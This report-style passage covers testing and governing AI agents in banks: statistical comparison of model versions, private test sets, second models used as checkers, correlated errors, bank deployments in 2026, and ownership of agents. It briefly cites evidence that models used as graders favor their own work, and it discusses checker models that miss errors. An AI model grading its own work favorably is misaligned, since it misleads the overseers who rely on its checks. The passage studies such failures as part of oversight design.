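Suppose the invented bank has 400 old payslips and statements for which staff have recorded the right answers. The old version of the document reader gets 380 right and the new one gets 384. The new version corrects 18 of the old one's errors but makes 14 new ones. The net gain of four has a standard error of √(18 + 14), or about 5.7, so the bank can't tell which version is better overall. It can still look for a pattern in the 14 new errors. If nine of them involve payslips from the same payroll company, the bank can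 send that company's payslips to underwriters until it finds a fix.

The bank needs to run each case several times. If the new version gets a certain payslip wrong one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time and five runs will miss it 33%. The bank should also keep the test set private, because if a vendor trained on the cases, the next version would look better than it is.

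Changes that a firm makes to an agent can call for new tests, as vendor updates do. In Daly (2026), *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says that firms should reassess their controls when they change an agent's instructions, connect it to a new tool or broaden its mandate. Dimitriadis would base the amount of retesting after each change on risk. Auditors should also test the full sequence of actions, including unexpected ones, because each step can pass its own check while the sequence as a whole causes harm.

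### Using one model to check another

People can't read everything these systems write, so banks may use a second model to check the first. In the account-opening example, if the checker caught 90% of errors and the agent then corrected them, the error rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and about 95% of accounts would be right. If the checker caught only 40% of errors, about 74% of accounts would be right.

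A model used to check another may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Buying the checker from another company helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of model built for grading. The language models also made nearly all of the grading model's confident errors. Some of these "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human graders who set the standard, but the bank still can't treat two such models as independent checks.

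Li and colleagues found that when language models graded finance reports, their scores differed from one another by 5.8 points on average, while experts' scores differed by 15.4. They call this "super-human scoring stability". The models' rankings also matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' rankings matched one another. But the comparison covered only 15 questions, and the researchers left out the cases where experts disagreed most. The models could also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites evidence that agreement between models doesn't mean they are correct, and that models used as graders favor their own work.

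The bank can test a checker as it tests underwriters, by planting errors and counting how many the checker finds. These should include errors the first model has actually made, because the checker may catch artificial errors but miss those it would make itself. Ordinary code is a better checker wherever a rule can determine whether an answer is correct. It can confirm that a payslip's deductions add up or that an account number matches the customer, and it won't repeat a language model's misreading of a sentence.

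### What banks allowed in late 2026

Banks describe some of their agents as colleagues, but a person still approves the important actions in most of the cases they have described in detail. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported in July that BNY's "digital employees" have their own logins and human managers. In October, *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a BNY agent that investigates late transfers and drafts replies, which a manager reviews before they are sent. BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%, but that doesn't show whether the answers were right.

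At UBS, agents can carry out trades and money transfers once a financial adviser approves them, according to Almazora. Morgan Stanley planned to test assistants that talk to clients at any hour, but said that agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. Tolomia reported in July that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents that could work for hours without human intervention. Running time alone is a poor measure of autonomy, because an agent can work for hours on a draft without being able to move money.

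Other banks use language models for high-volume work. Barclays processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Anthropic's Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). The article also reports that Amalgamated Bank and the technology company FIS project that an agent will cut the time for investigating a money-laundering case by about 98%. A five-hour investigation would then take six minutes, which would leave a person little time to check the work. Executives at the Canadian bank BMO promoted the use of agents in card servicing alongside its quarterly results on 2 December, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026).

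A more cautious design uses the language model only to explain decisions that other parts of the system make. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system that looks for money mules, people who pass on stolen money through their accounts. One model raises the alert, a language model writes an explanation, and an analyst investigates. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to 89% after the system replaced fixed rules. Better detection probably accounts for most of the increase, so it is weak evidence that the explanations helped. Analysts did say the explanations made alerts easier to assess.

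Banks trust outside agents less than their own. Daly reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked agents that customers bring from other companies, because the banks struggle to tell authorised activity from a rogue agent's. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the limit the banks set in October is that such agents may see accounts but can't move money on their own.

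There are good reasons to doubt the larger claims. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution because banks have no clear definition of an agent and no agreed way to measure the return on one. Most of the accounts above come from banks or their suppliers, which benefit from sounding advanced. In a KPMG survey that Almazora cites, 51% of banks were piloting agents, but a pilot may involve only a few staff. The claims are also hard to reconcile with the British survey described earlier, in which only 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents.

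### Who should own these systems

Some banks will want their model-risk teams to take charge of language models and agents. These teams know how to test a system independently, keep an inventory and block a launch. Without their involvement, business units may judge their own work. Examiners already use model-risk principles when they ask about AI, according to Tolomia, even though the April 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic systems.

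One argument against making model-risk teams responsible for agents is that a team that specialises in default probabilities may not notice that an agent's login opens the payroll system. Reuters reports that banks are bringing agents into the programmes they use to manage staff identities and access, which security teams usually run. Model-risk teams are also short of people, and they couldn't independently validate a system they owned.

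The last objection rules out making the model-risk team the owner, but the team should still be involved. At the invented bank, the head of cards should own the refund agent and answer for its mistakes. The model-risk team should test the agent's outputs, the security team should control its access, and either team should be able to stop it. The owner must send every proposed change to both teams, because a new tool can give the agent more power even if its test scores stay the same, and a new model version can answer differently with the same access.
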